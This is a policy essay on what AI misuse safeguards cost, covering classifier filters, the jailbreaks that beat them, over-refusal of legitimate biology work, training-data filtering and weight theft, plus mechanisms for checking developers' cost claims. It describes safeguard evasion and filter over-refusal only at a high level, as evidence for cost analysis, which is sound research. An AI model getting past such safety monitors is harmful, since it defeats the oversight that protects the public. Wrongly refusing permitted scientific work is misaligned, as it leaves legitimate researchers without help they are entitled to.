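Developers already run some of the safeguards that a law might require, so part of the cost is known from experience. The best-documented safeguards are filters that stop a model from helping people make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which has promised to add such protections as its models become more capable. Unlike most regulated firms, Anthropic has some reason to make safeguards look cheap, because it supports stricter laws and wants customers to see it as a safe company.

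### Filters against weapons

A misuse filter is usually a second, smaller AI model that monitors the main one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version that Anthropic published. The researchers listed permitted and forbidden topics, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained two filters on the examples. One filter checks the user's request, and the other checks the main model's response as it is generated and can stop the answer partway. Both filters add computing to every query and sometimes block harmless requests.

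To test the safeguards, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past them on nearly every dangerous question in a field. The table compares three versions of the filters.

| | Extra computing | Ordinary traffic refused | Result of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, all weapons topics | More than the next version | About 44% | People found no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
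| Early 2025 version, chemical weapons only | 23.7% | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters | Blocked 95% of automated attacks |
| January 2026 version, all weapons topics | About 1% | 0.05% | People found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours |

The 2025 paper reports thousands of hours of human testing for a prototype and a small rise in refusals for a second system. The prototype withstood the human testers but refused too much traffic to be sold. The second system was tested only against automated attacks. Its refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is about 19 more refusals. When the researchers applied the second system's method to all the weapons topics, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

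The 2025 design was also weaker than it had first appeared. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers later found four universal jailbreaks against it, after an average of 27 hours' work. A regulator who had taken 23.7% as the overhead needed to stop such attacks would have been mistaken, because the filter didn't stop them.

Fixing the weakness made the filter more expensive at first. A single filter that reads the request and the answer together roughly halved the rate of serious failures but cost 50% more to run. In the next, cheaper design, a small filter screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about a tenth, to a larger filter. The small filter costs about a third as much to run as the large one, so the pair costs about 43% (1/3 + 1/10) of what it would cost to run the large one on everything. A newer underlying model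 and better software reduced the cost further. The researchers then put a probe in the first stage, which costs almost nothing because it is a simple calculation on numbers that the main model has already produced.

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold total saving, but they measure it from the more expensive design. If the 2025 filters added 23.7% to the running cost, that design would add about 36%. A fortieth of that is 0.9%, which fits Anthropic's figure of about 1% for the finished system. The added running cost therefore fell by a factor of roughly 25 from the 2025 version in a year, and the protection improved.

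*The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a higher figure, close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. The two figures may be compatible, because a filter makes up a larger share of the cost of a cheap model than of an expensive one. Amodei worries that competitors could save money by dropping their filters. If a law required filters, every developer it covered would bear the cost. None of these percentages includes the salaries of the people who designed and tested the filters.

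A low average refusal rate can also hide a much higher rate for a few users. In the 2025 tests, the filters wrongly refused about 26% of a set of hard chemistry questions but only 1.5% of an easier set. If one request in 200 concerned biology or chemistry, and all the wrongful refusals fell on those requests, a refusal rate of 0.05% across all traffic would mean that one in ten biology and chemistry requests was wrongly refused.

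Some models achieve similar protection while refusing far fewer harmless requests. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study by outside researchers, tested how three Claude models handled biological sequences, including some for toxins. Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins, a difference that could be due to chance, but only 7% of the harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, refused almost none of the harmless sequences but also none of the toxins.

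### Stronger models, wider filters

The cost of safeguards has fallen rapidly for models of similar capability, but Anthropic broadened its safeguards in June 2026 when it released Fable 5, a much more capable model. Anthropic said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, because it was worried about well-resourced groups and the new model was better at real laboratory problems. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests, and many cybersecurity requests, to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

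Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That could be up to a hundred times the 0.05% in the table, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 5% figure counts whole sessions and covers several subjects, while the 0.05% figure covers only weapons.

Anthropic chose broad filters partly because waiting for more precise ones would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A developer who says that a safeguard will delay a model may therefore be right about a precise safeguard, even though a cruder one is available immediately. The cruder one spares the developer the delay but burdens the biologists who can't use the model as a result.

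The filters then became more precise. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it sent to a weaker model by about 85%. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, which used the August filters. Together, these cuts leave about 9% of the original number (0.15 × 0.6). In cybersecurity, two successive cuts of about 60% leave about 16%. These results are approximate because Anthropic measured the changes on different mixes of products.

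Most of the August improvement was for everyday questions about health and school biology. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research, so the remaining 9% probably includes many of the requests where a refusal does the user the most harm.

The broad filters did not fully work either. Before launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Later in June somebody got past the safeguards, which prompted the government's ban on users who aren't US citizens, and Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer restrictions. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter stops that technique in over 99% of cases, but this doesn't show how well it stops others. The revenue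 lost while the models were unavailable probably cost Anthropic far more than running the filters.

Anthropic says the November filters are as strong as the ones they replaced, but a regulator should want outside tests of that, because a company can easily cut wrongful refusals by allowing more requests. According to a document Anthropic published about Fable 5.1, the company instead kept a wider safety margin for that model because it had become better at cyberattacks, and accepted that this would block some harmless work.

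The cost of blocking any given list of requests has fallen quickly, but the list of requests to block has grown as models have improved. A rule that requires the same safeguard every year will probably become cheaper to follow, but one that requires enough protection for whatever the newest model can do may not. That second kind of rule will probably be most expensive just after a model crosses a new capability threshold.

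### One model, two versions

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model, released in November. Comparing them offers an unusually direct way to see how much use is lost to a safeguard. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong filters for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, which relaxes those filters for approved work. Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens, so users don't pay extra for the stronger filters.

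The filters make little difference to general technical work. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The margin of error on earlier runs of this test was about four points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a larger gap on a coding test in September, when Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. When the filters are triggered during these tests, a weaker model usually finishes the task, which reduces the loss in score.

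Scores like these are averages over many tasks, most of which never trigger a filter. A biologist whose requests all trigger one gets every answer from Opus 5, the model that now handles blocked biology questions. Opus 5 scored about 29% on the same scientific test, well under half of Fable's score. The test covers more than biology, so the gap is only a rough guide to what the biologist loses.

Results from an exercise that Anthropic ran to measure the danger, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz 2026), also suggest how much the filter slows legitimate work. Expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. These are guesses about work that nobody did, and no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But if they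 are roughly right, a legitimate team that has to use the weaker model loses about a week on a project of that size. The filter is meant to slow malicious teams, which would lose about the same amount of time.

Access programmes can reduce this loss without removing the filter for everyone. Security firms and life scientists can apply for Mythos, and large customers can use it to scan their own code even if they haven't joined the programme. The loss then falls mainly on people who are waiting for approval or don't qualify. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations, so a foreign university could have lost a lot because of a safeguard that barely affected an approved American laboratory. Anthropic has not published how many applicants it has turned down or how many sales it has lost, and a regulator would need both figures to estimate the total loss.

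Safeguards can also reduce customers' privacy, which the test scores don't measure. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all customers' traffic for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. Some businesses can't allow this. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a system that stores the data on the customer's own servers, and until that is ready, it lets eligible customers opt out of storage. The opt-out makes the safeguard less of a burden for them partly by giving up some of the protection.

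### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without the filter on the company's servers. Developers of open models therefore sometimes say that nobody can safeguard these models. This is true of a shutdown switch, but a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that every copy lacks that knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training language models from scratch on ordinary text and on text without material about dangerous biology. A quick search for suspicious terms selected documents for a trained filter to examine, which kept the extra computing below 1% of that used for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological threats and about as well as the unfiltered models on everything else. These results held even when the researchers trained the filtered models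 on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material.

That is much better than earlier safeguards for open models, but 300 million tokens is a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions used to train even a small language model. The result shows that casual tampering fails, but a well-funded group might still succeed. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example through a search tool. Filtering is better at removing specialised knowledge than general skills. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data, but a model that has learned to program well has already learned much of what it needs to attack software.

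The evidence is thinner for models that design proteins or genomes, where filtering is already the usual safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Other researchers then restored some of the model's dangerous abilities by training it on the missing genomes. Nobody had measured how much protection the filtering added, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. Studies of language models are more encouraging. One found that filtering reduces dangerous knowledge more in larger models, but it tested no model above 1.8 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model.

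Filtering training data adds little to computing costs, but it can still be expensive for a developer that wants to give approved scientists access to what was removed. Anthropic can offer Fable to the public and Mythos to approved scientists because both use the same underlying model. A developer that removes virology from the training data would have to train another version for vaccine researchers.

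### Protecting the weights

Filters on a company's servers also stop working if somebody steals the weights. The cost of preventing theft depends heavily on who the thief is. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to steal weights. It defined five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable governments.

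Many of the early steps are ordinary good practice, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer employees access them. Another early step is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. If a model takes up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying it out takes more than 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic adopted such a limit in May 2025, among more than 100 security measures, but it did not claim that these measures would stop a government that specifically targeted the company.

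RAND's researchers thought the highest level would need isolated networks, secure hardware that was not yet available, and probably help from intelligence agencies. Much of the cost would be indirect, because researchers work more slowly when they can't freely move data or connect to the internet. There are no public measurements of that slowdown comparable to those for filters. A developer that says it can't reach the highest level by next year may well be right, but the same claim about the lower levels is much less believable.

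Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop every kind of theft, because a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to do this, often through thousands of fake accounts, so it also has to pay for filters to detect copying.

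## How much should a regulator discount a developer's claim?

Suppose a regulator proposes requiring a safeguard on every model above a capability threshold. Its staff expect this to cost a typical developer about $10 million a year, but one developer says it would cost $100 million. These numbers, like the others in this section's worked examples, are invented. Officials could accept the developer's figure, treat it as the most the safeguard could cost, divide it by the factor by which industries have overstated costs in the past, or weigh it against other evidence.

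The best reason to accept a developer's cost figure is that the developer knows its own systems and the regulator doesn't. But believing such figures rewards exaggeration. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, model an expert who wants an audience to believe that a number is higher than it is. Some listeners take the expert literally, while others understand the expert's motives and work out the truth. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million, and the developer wants its audience's average estimate to be $75 million. If half the audience takes its figure literally, it has to claim $100 million, and if only a quarter does, it has to claim $150 million. So even a regulator that isn't fooled may receive an inflated figure, because legislators and journalists will read it too.

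Treating a developer's claimed cost as an upper bound is safer than choosing a discount. If the developer claims a rule would cost $100 million a year and the rule is worth more than that, officials can adopt it without settling the dispute. But a developer can underestimate its own costs, as companies did before the Sarbanes-Oxley audits. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising its own proposals, describes a more careful upper estimate, in which analysts rank the costs of comparable projects and choose the figure that only one in ten exceeded. Nobody has ranked the costs of enough AI safeguards to use this method.

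### Why not just halve it?

Industry's forecasts for car and fuel rules were typically two to five times the later cost, so halving a developer's figure may seem cautious. The Green Book is a respectable precedent for this kind of correction. It tells officials to adjust their estimates by the average error in past forecasts for similar proposals, and to reduce the adjustment as they deal with specific risks. But its adjustment raises cost estimates instead of lowering them, because government projects usually cost more than forecast.

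Developers can defeat a fixed discount by inflating their figures. If they know that the regulator halves every figure, a developer with a true cost of $50 million can claim $100 million. If it honestly reports $50 million, the regulator will conclude that the cost is $25 million. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, finds the same problem in a more general model. Listeners expect exaggeration, so even people who dislike lying exaggerate to avoid being underestimated.

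In this model, how much a developer exaggerates depends on what misleading the regulator costs it, for example through audits, penalties or the work of falsifying records. Suppose a developer gains $1 million for every extra million that the regulator believes, and its expected penalty, in millions, is 0.02 times the square of the exaggeration. Exaggerating by $10 million then costs it $2 million, and exaggerating by $25 million costs it $12.5 million. Beyond $25 million, each further million adds more than a million to the penalty, so the developer exaggerates by $25 million whatever its true cost. If its true cost is $25 million, it claims $50 million, and a regulator that halves the claim gets the right answer. If its true cost is $100 million, it claims $125 million, and halving gives $62.5 million, which is far too low.

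Doubling the penalty would halve the exaggeration to $12.5 million, which is a good reason to audit claims. But a regulator rarely knows enough about a developer's gains and fears to calculate how much to discount its claim.

The historical ratios also vary too much to support a single discount. Across the seven car and fuel rules, industry's forecast was 1.5 to 10 times the later cost, so if a developer claims $100 million, the actual cost could be anywhere from $10 million to $67 million. Averaging the ratios doesn't help much because, as Simpson showed, a few very low actual costs can make the average ratio high even when forecasts are unbiased.

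### Weighing the claim against other evidence

A better method is to combine the developer's figure with the regulator's own, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Cost forecasts tend to be wrong by a multiple, so it makes sense to do this in logarithms. Let *R* be the regulator's median estimate, *C* the developer's claim, and *b* the typical ratio of past claims to later costs. Let *s* be the standard deviation of each estimate in natural logarithms, with *s*(R) for the regulator's and *s*(C) for the corrected claim. Then:

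weight on the claim: *w* = *s*(R)² / (*s*(R)² + *s*(C)²)

combined median = *R*^(1 − *w*) × (*C*/*b*)^*w*

The regulator's median estimate of the cost is $10 million, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in natural log units, so it sees about a two-thirds chance that the true cost is within a factor of 2.7 of $10 million, or between $3.7 million and $27 million. Past claims about similar rules were typically twice the actual cost, so the regulator halves the developer's $100 million estimate to $50 million. If the corrected estimate has a standard deviation of 0.8, its weight is 1/(1 + 0.64), or 0.61, and the combined median is 10^0.39 × 50^0.61, or about $26.7 million.

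If the rule is unlike any that researchers have studied, the typical past exaggeration is a less reliable guide. A regulator can account for this by raising the standard deviation of the corrected claim to 1.5, which reduces the claim's weight to 0.31 and the combined median to about $16.4 million.

| | Familiar kind of rule | Unfamiliar rule | Unfamiliar rule, and the regulator is equally unsure |
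|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the regulator's estimate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation of the corrected claim | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Weight on the claim | 61% | 31% | 50% |
| Combined median | $26.7 million | $16.4 million | $22.4 million |
| Average of the possible costs | $32 million | $23 million | $39 million |

The right-hand column is probably closest to AI, because a rule that is new to the developer is usually new to the regulator too. Greater uncertainty makes very high costs more plausible, which gives this column the highest average of the three, though not the highest median. Officials who want to compare costs with benefits should use the average. A regulator with little reason to trust a developer's figure therefore still can't assume that an unfamiliar rule will be cheap.

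A developer's claim is not a safe upper bound on the true cost. Based on the same numbers, if officials had only the corrected claim to go on, the true cost would have about a one-in-five chance of exceeding the developer's original $100 million for a familiar rule, and about a one-in-three chance for an unfamiliar one.

The formula assumes that the two estimates have independent errors. If the regulator's staff got their data from the developer, the combined figure will look more certain than it is. Asking other companies helps, but officials who pick the lowest estimate risk the winner's curse that Harrington and colleagues describe. If three honest experts each gave an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.8, the lowest would typically be about half the true cost.

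### When the developer says it can't be done

A developer's claim that a rule cannot be met has no figure to correct, but officials can still ask how often developers would make the claim if it were false. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a proposed rule is infeasible. Suppose also that developers call a rule infeasible 95% of the time when it is and 60% of the time when it isn't. Out of 1,000 such rules, developers would make the claim about 285 of the 300 infeasible ones and 420 of the 700 feasible ones. The claim would be true in 285 of those 705 cases, so hearing it should raise the officials' estimate from 30% to about 40%.

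A regulator would learn more when developers did not call a rule infeasible. They would make no such claim about 15 of the infeasible rules and 280 of the feasible ones, so a rule that nobody called infeasible would have only a 5% chance of being infeasible. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, it predicted serious harm to innovation but did not name any duty that it couldn't meet. A regulator could reasonably treat that omission as evidence that OpenAI could have complied.

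Kartik's model suggests another reason why extreme claims are such weak evidence. When a scale has a top, people whose true values are high make claims near the top, and listeners can no longer tell them apart. "Impossible" is the top of the scale for claims about safety rules, so a developer may use the word whether meeting a rule would take a difficult year of engineering or would involve a contradiction.

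Now suppose a rival already appears to run the safeguard on a similar model. Officials might see this in 5% of cases where the rule is infeasible, perhaps because the rival's safeguard is weaker than it looks. They might see it in only 50% of cases where the rule is feasible, since companies often don't build safeguards that nobody requires. Of the 705 rules that developers called infeasible, a rival would appear to comply with about 14 that are actually infeasible and 210 that are feasible. The chance that the rule is infeasible therefore falls from 40% to about 6%. If no rival appears to have the safeguard, the chance rises to 56%, a much smaller change.

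A rival's success counts for this much only if the rival is comparable to the developer making the claim. Honda's engine didn't prove that the whole industry could meet the 1975 limits in time. Similarly, a filter on one AI company's servers doesn't prove that a developer of open models can comply. A laboratory demonstration may be about as likely whether or not the rule is feasible, and if so, the estimate should stay at 40%.

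Officials can also make claims more informative by threatening to audit them. If that threat meant that developers called only 10% of feasible rules infeasible, a claim of infeasibility would be right about 80% of the time. Repeated claims add less evidence than they seem to. For example, five developers who sign the same trade association letter have made only one claim.

### Does the history apply to AI?

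AI developers are likely to overstate costs too, because the technology improves unusually quickly. The cost of running Anthropic's weapons filters, for example, fell about 25-fold in a year. AI may also reduce the cost of complying with its own regulation. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a working paper from the research organisation LawAI, argues that AI agents will increasingly be able to test models for weaknesses, write transparency reports and train staff. A developer that prices these tasks at today's salaries will overstate the cost if AI soon does most of the work.

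Developers also have strong incentives to influence the rules. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry before the 2026 midterm elections. That is over 160 times the highest estimate, based on Rinehart's figures, of what New York's draft law would have cost one developer in its first year. The comparison is loose because the donors care about many laws and disagree about some. Anthropic, for example, is a donor and has supported stricter rules. But spending on this scale suggests that paperwork is not the donors' main concern.

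The history is also less useful for AI because only a few companies train frontier models and they design most of their safeguards themselves. One company's mistake or exaggeration can therefore distort the whole estimate.

AI safeguards also have to withstand people who are trying to defeat them, which sulphur dioxide scrubbers do not. Anthropic had to redesign its 2025 filters after testers got past them, then widen them for a more capable model. Past rules therefore give a regulator more reason to discount a developer's claims about the cost of a fixed safeguard than its claims about the cost of staying ahead of attackers.

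Delay may matter more for AI than for most industries researchers have studied. *Automated Compliance* points out that if a law makes developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights, better AI can't shorten the wait. It also cites a study of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which found that the law caused about a third of the apps on Google's app store to disappear. Studies of past rules mostly left out losses like these, so they give a regulator little basis for discounting a claim about delay.

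Nobody has published a before-and-after study of what AI safety rules cost, but there is some direct evidence on delays to AI models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report by the AI policy research centre GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, and data protection rules seemed to be the main obstacle. They found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any of the cases.

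Developers are right that regulation can keep models out of a market, but the study gives only weak evidence about safety rules. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the study period, and officials could not yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports that the researchers warned enforcement could still create barriers. The study also relied on public sources to identify causes, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator rather than admit its product wasn't ready.

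How officials apply a rule also seems to matter. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, but delays were more common in the EU. GovAI attributes this to tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applied to AI. In the first five months of 2026, companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

A regulator should divide a claim into parts before discounting it. Suppose a developer says a rule would cost it $100 million, with $40 million for testing and paperwork and $60 million in sales lost to delay. Past overestimates and automation may justify halving the first part, which would reduce the total to $80 million. Halving the whole claim would reduce it to $50 million without good evidence that the developer had overstated the delay. The regulator would have to check the delay separately, using release schedules and sales records.

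### When the developer wants permission

Developers sometimes gain by understating how much safety work remains, rather than by making safety look expensive. Under a law that lets officials block dangerous models, a developer that wants to release a model has to convince them that its safeguards are adequate.

The closest parallel is public works, where promoters need approval before they can build. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared forecast and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded the forecast in 86% of them, and the average overrun across all projects was 28%. Rail projects overran by about 45% on average and roads by about 20%. The researchers argue that promoters often leave out safety and environmental costs at first to make a project look cheap.

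They conclude that lying explains the pattern better than error does, though they admit they haven't proved it. Osland and Strand (2010), in *The Politics and Institutions of Project Approval*, criticise this theory. Whatever the promoters' motives, a regulator can use the direction of the error. If a developer seeking approval estimated its remaining safety work at $100 million, and its forecasts were as optimistic as the average transport forecast, the corrected figure would be $128 million. A regulator that halved every claim would arrive at $50 million. The 28% average is itself only a rough guide, because the errors had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

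A developer's claims can change with its circumstances. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it had put one demanding set of safeguards in place alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but that the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company was at the same time dropping its promise to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. It kept its existing protections but turned some future ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

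Both statements suited Anthropic, since the first made its current models look responsibly managed and the second helped justify dropping the promise. They may still be true. RAND's researchers had independently concluded that nobody could yet achieve the highest level of security for model weights. But if a safeguard is impossible only because a company adopting it alone would fall behind its competitors, that is not an objection to a law that binds the competitors too. A regulator therefore needs to know how much of the difficulty comes from competition and how much from technology.

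### What to ask the developer

The developer holds most of the evidence, so it is reasonable to expect it to produce some, as the court did when carmakers said they couldn't meet the 1975 emission limits. Good questions make a vague claim specific enough to check:

- Is the objection about direct spending, delay, the deadline or technical feasibility? If several apply, how much of the total does each account for?
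- Which of these costs would the company pay even without the rule, and which existing staff and systems could it use?
- How many models does the estimate cover, and how much of the cost recurs each year?
- Which method of compliance does it assume? What cheaper methods did engineers consider, and why did they reject them?
- If the safeguard doesn't work, which test did it fail, and can an outside expert repeat the test?
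- Would more time solve the problem? If so, how much, and does success depend on a supplier, an auditor or the government?
- If a rival already has the safeguard, what makes this company's model different?
- What has the company told investors, customers and the officials who approve its releases about the same safeguard?

A developer may refuse to answer because some of the details could help attackers or competitors, so a refusal doesn't prove that it exaggerated. Officials can offer to examine those details in confidence. If the developer still provides nothing that anyone can check, its claim deserves little more weight than the 10 percentage points in the infeasibility example.

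### Would a different cost change the decision?

Investigating a claim takes time, so officials should first check whether the answer could change their decision. HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, does this with a "switching value", the figure at which a proposal stops being worth its cost. Its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an invented project with benefits of £3.54 million, an initial investment of £2 million and other costs of £958,000. The investment could rise to £2.58 million before total costs exceeded the benefits, so a dispute over whether it will be £2 million or £2.3 million doesn't affect the decision.

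Suppose officials value the AI safeguard's benefits at $150 million a year. They should adopt the rule even if the developer's cost estimate of $100 million is right. If the benefits are only $5 million, the rule costs too much even at the regulator's estimate of $10 million. The dispute matters if the benefits are about $40 million. The combined estimate for a familiar rule averages $32 million, which would favour the safeguard, but there would still be about a one-in-four chance that it cost more than it was worth, so better evidence could change the decision.

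Officials may be unable to put a value on preventing an AI catastrophe, but they can calculate how much a safeguard would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would help prevent a disaster that caused $1 billion of damage. To pay for itself, it would have to cut the annual chance of that disaster by 10 percentage points. If it cost $32 million a year, the required cut would be 3.2 points. For a disaster that caused $100 billion of damage, the required cuts would be 0.1 and 0.032 points. Nobody can estimate such risks precisely enough to tell those two figures apart, so officials would learn more by studying the risk than by arguing about the cost.

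The switching value also depends on what the law asks. If a rule only has to be affordable for the industry, as with OSHA's limits, the switching value is the cost that would threaten the industry's survival. If each developer has annual revenue of $10 billion, a claimed cost of $100 million is 1% of that, so officials could accept the claim in full and still find the rule affordable.

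## What can a rule do when the claim cannot be settled, or is true?

Even after questioning a developer thoroughly, a regulator may still not know whether a safeguard will cost $10 million a year or $100 million. It then needs a rule that gives the developer a reason to be honest, or one that does limited harm if the regulator guesses wrong. The problem is harder if the developer is right that the safeguard is impossible, because somebody has to decide whether the model goes ahead without it.

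### Making a false report unprofitable

Firms that expect a fixed number of pollution permits gain by overstating the cost of clean-up, while firms that expect a fee gain by understating it. Kwerel (1977), in *To Tell the Truth*, combined permits and fees so that these incentives to misstate costs cancel out. In the scheme, as Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980) describe it in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, the regulator asks firms about their costs and uses the answers to decide how many tradable permits to issue. It also promises to buy back any permits firms don't need, at a price based on the same answers.

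Suppose many firms together emit *e* tons of a pollutant. One more ton does *e* dollars of damage, and the regulator knows this. Preventing one more ton costs the firms 100 − *e* dollars, so the first cuts are almost free and later ones are expensive. Only the firms know that the number in this cost formula is 100.

The best level of emissions is the one at which another ton does as much damage as it would cost to prevent. That means *e* = 100 − *e*, or 50 tons. If the firms report *r* instead of 100, the regulator solves *e* = *r* − *e*, issues *r*/2 permits, and offers to buy them back for *r*/2 dollars each.

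| Reported figure | Permits issued | Buy-back price | Permit price without the buy-back | Permit price with it | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | $40 | $60 | $60 | 40 tons |
| 100 (the truth) | 50 | $50 | $50 | $50 | 50 tons |
| 120 | 60 | $60 | $40 | $60 | 40 tons |

If the firms exaggerate and report 120, the regulator issues 60 permits. When emissions are at 60 tons, preventing another ton costs $40, so permits would normally sell for that much. But nobody will sell a permit for $40 when the government pays $60. Firms therefore cut emissions to 40 tons, where preventing another ton would cost $60, and sell the 20 spare permits back to the government.

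If the firms report 80, they get only 40 permits. Cutting to 40 tons again raises the cost of the last ton to $60, so permits sell for $60 and nobody uses the $40 buy-back. For any report *r*, the price is the higher of *r*/2 and 100 − *r*/2. These are equal when *r* is 100, and any other report raises one of them, and so raises the price.

Honest firms pay $2,500 for 50 permits and $1,250 for clean-up, a total of $3,750. Firms that tell either lie pay $2,400 for the 40 permits they use and $1,800 for clean-up, a total of $4,200.

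Dasgupta and colleagues point out that this depends on a perfectly competitive permit market, and therefore on many firms. If the firms in the example agreed to bid almost nothing for the permits, lying would save them money. They could report 120, spend $1,800 on clean-up and get $1,200 back for the spare permits, for a total cost of $600, compared with $1,250 if they reported honestly. Only a few companies train frontier AI models, and they could coordinate much more easily than hundreds of factories could.

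The scheme also needs something to trade. In AI, the most obvious candidate is computing power, and the SAFE AI Act would let officials limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", according to Hashim and colleagues. But Dasgupta and colleagues warn that the scheme becomes cumbersome or unworkable if one firm's pollution does more harm than another's. The same amount of computing is more dangerous at a company with weak safeguards than at one with strong ones, so the permits would not be interchangeable.

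Finally, the regulator has to know how much damage each unit does. If it gets this wrong, firms in Kwerel's scheme will still report their costs honestly, but the regulator will issue the wrong number of permits. For AI catastrophes, the damage is much harder to estimate than the cost of a safeguard.

Even under ideal conditions, honesty is a firm's best strategy in Kwerel's scheme only if the other firms are honest too. Dasgupta and colleagues propose a tax that removes this condition. Each firm pays for the total damage from pollution plus the costs that the other firms report, adjusted by a sum that its own report can't affect. Apart from that adjustment, a firm's tax and its own clean-up costs add up to the total cost to society, so it does best by telling the truth whatever the others do. The regulator doesn't need a permit market but must still know how much damage pollution does.

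A simpler idea, which the economics text *Regulation with Information Asymmetry* works through, is to pay firms for admitting that their costs are low. If a low-cost firm would gain $3 million by pretending to have high costs, a reward of slightly more than $3 million removes the temptation. A high-cost firm must also lose more than the reward by claiming that its costs are low, or it will lie to collect the money. Legislators might struggle to justify paying AI companies for admitting that their safety costs are low.

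The economist Roland Fryer has proposed letting AI companies choose between two sets of rules. According to a summary by the blogger aritang, a company could open itself fully to a certified auditor in return for lighter duties, or keep its secrets and accept strict liability for any harm. A careful company would have little to lose from the audit, while a careless one would fear it and choose liability, so the choice would show whether a company was careful. But some companies don't know how risky their systems are, and liability is a weak deterrent if a disaster would cost more than the company is worth.

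### Waivers, fees, proof and reviews

Regulators more often use simpler devices. Most of these don't reveal the true cost, but they make a wrong guess less harmful.

A temporary waiver gives firms more time but imposes a lesser duty in the meantime. When EPA suspended the 1975 car limits for a year, it set interim limits that still forced manufacturers to make catalytic converters work in California. Similarly, an AI developer that needs six months to build a precise misuse filter could use a broad one until then, or offer the model only to approved users.

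The weakness of waivers is that officials can keep renewing them, as Congress and EPA did with the car limits until the early 1980s. Waivers are also unfair to a company that spent money to comply on time and must face competitors that did not.

Charging companies that miss a limit a penalty deals with the unfairness to those that meet it. Under the US Clean Air Act, a maker of heavy truck engines that can't meet a new limit may be able to pay a penalty on each engine and keep selling. EPA has to set the penalty high enough that companies that met the limit are not at a disadvantage, and raise it over time. In 2012 Navistar needed this option because it had chosen a different technology from its rivals and could not meet a limit on nitrogen oxides. EPA capped the penalty at about $1,900 an engine. Navistar's rivals sued, and a court threw out the penalty because EPA had not first asked for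 public comment.

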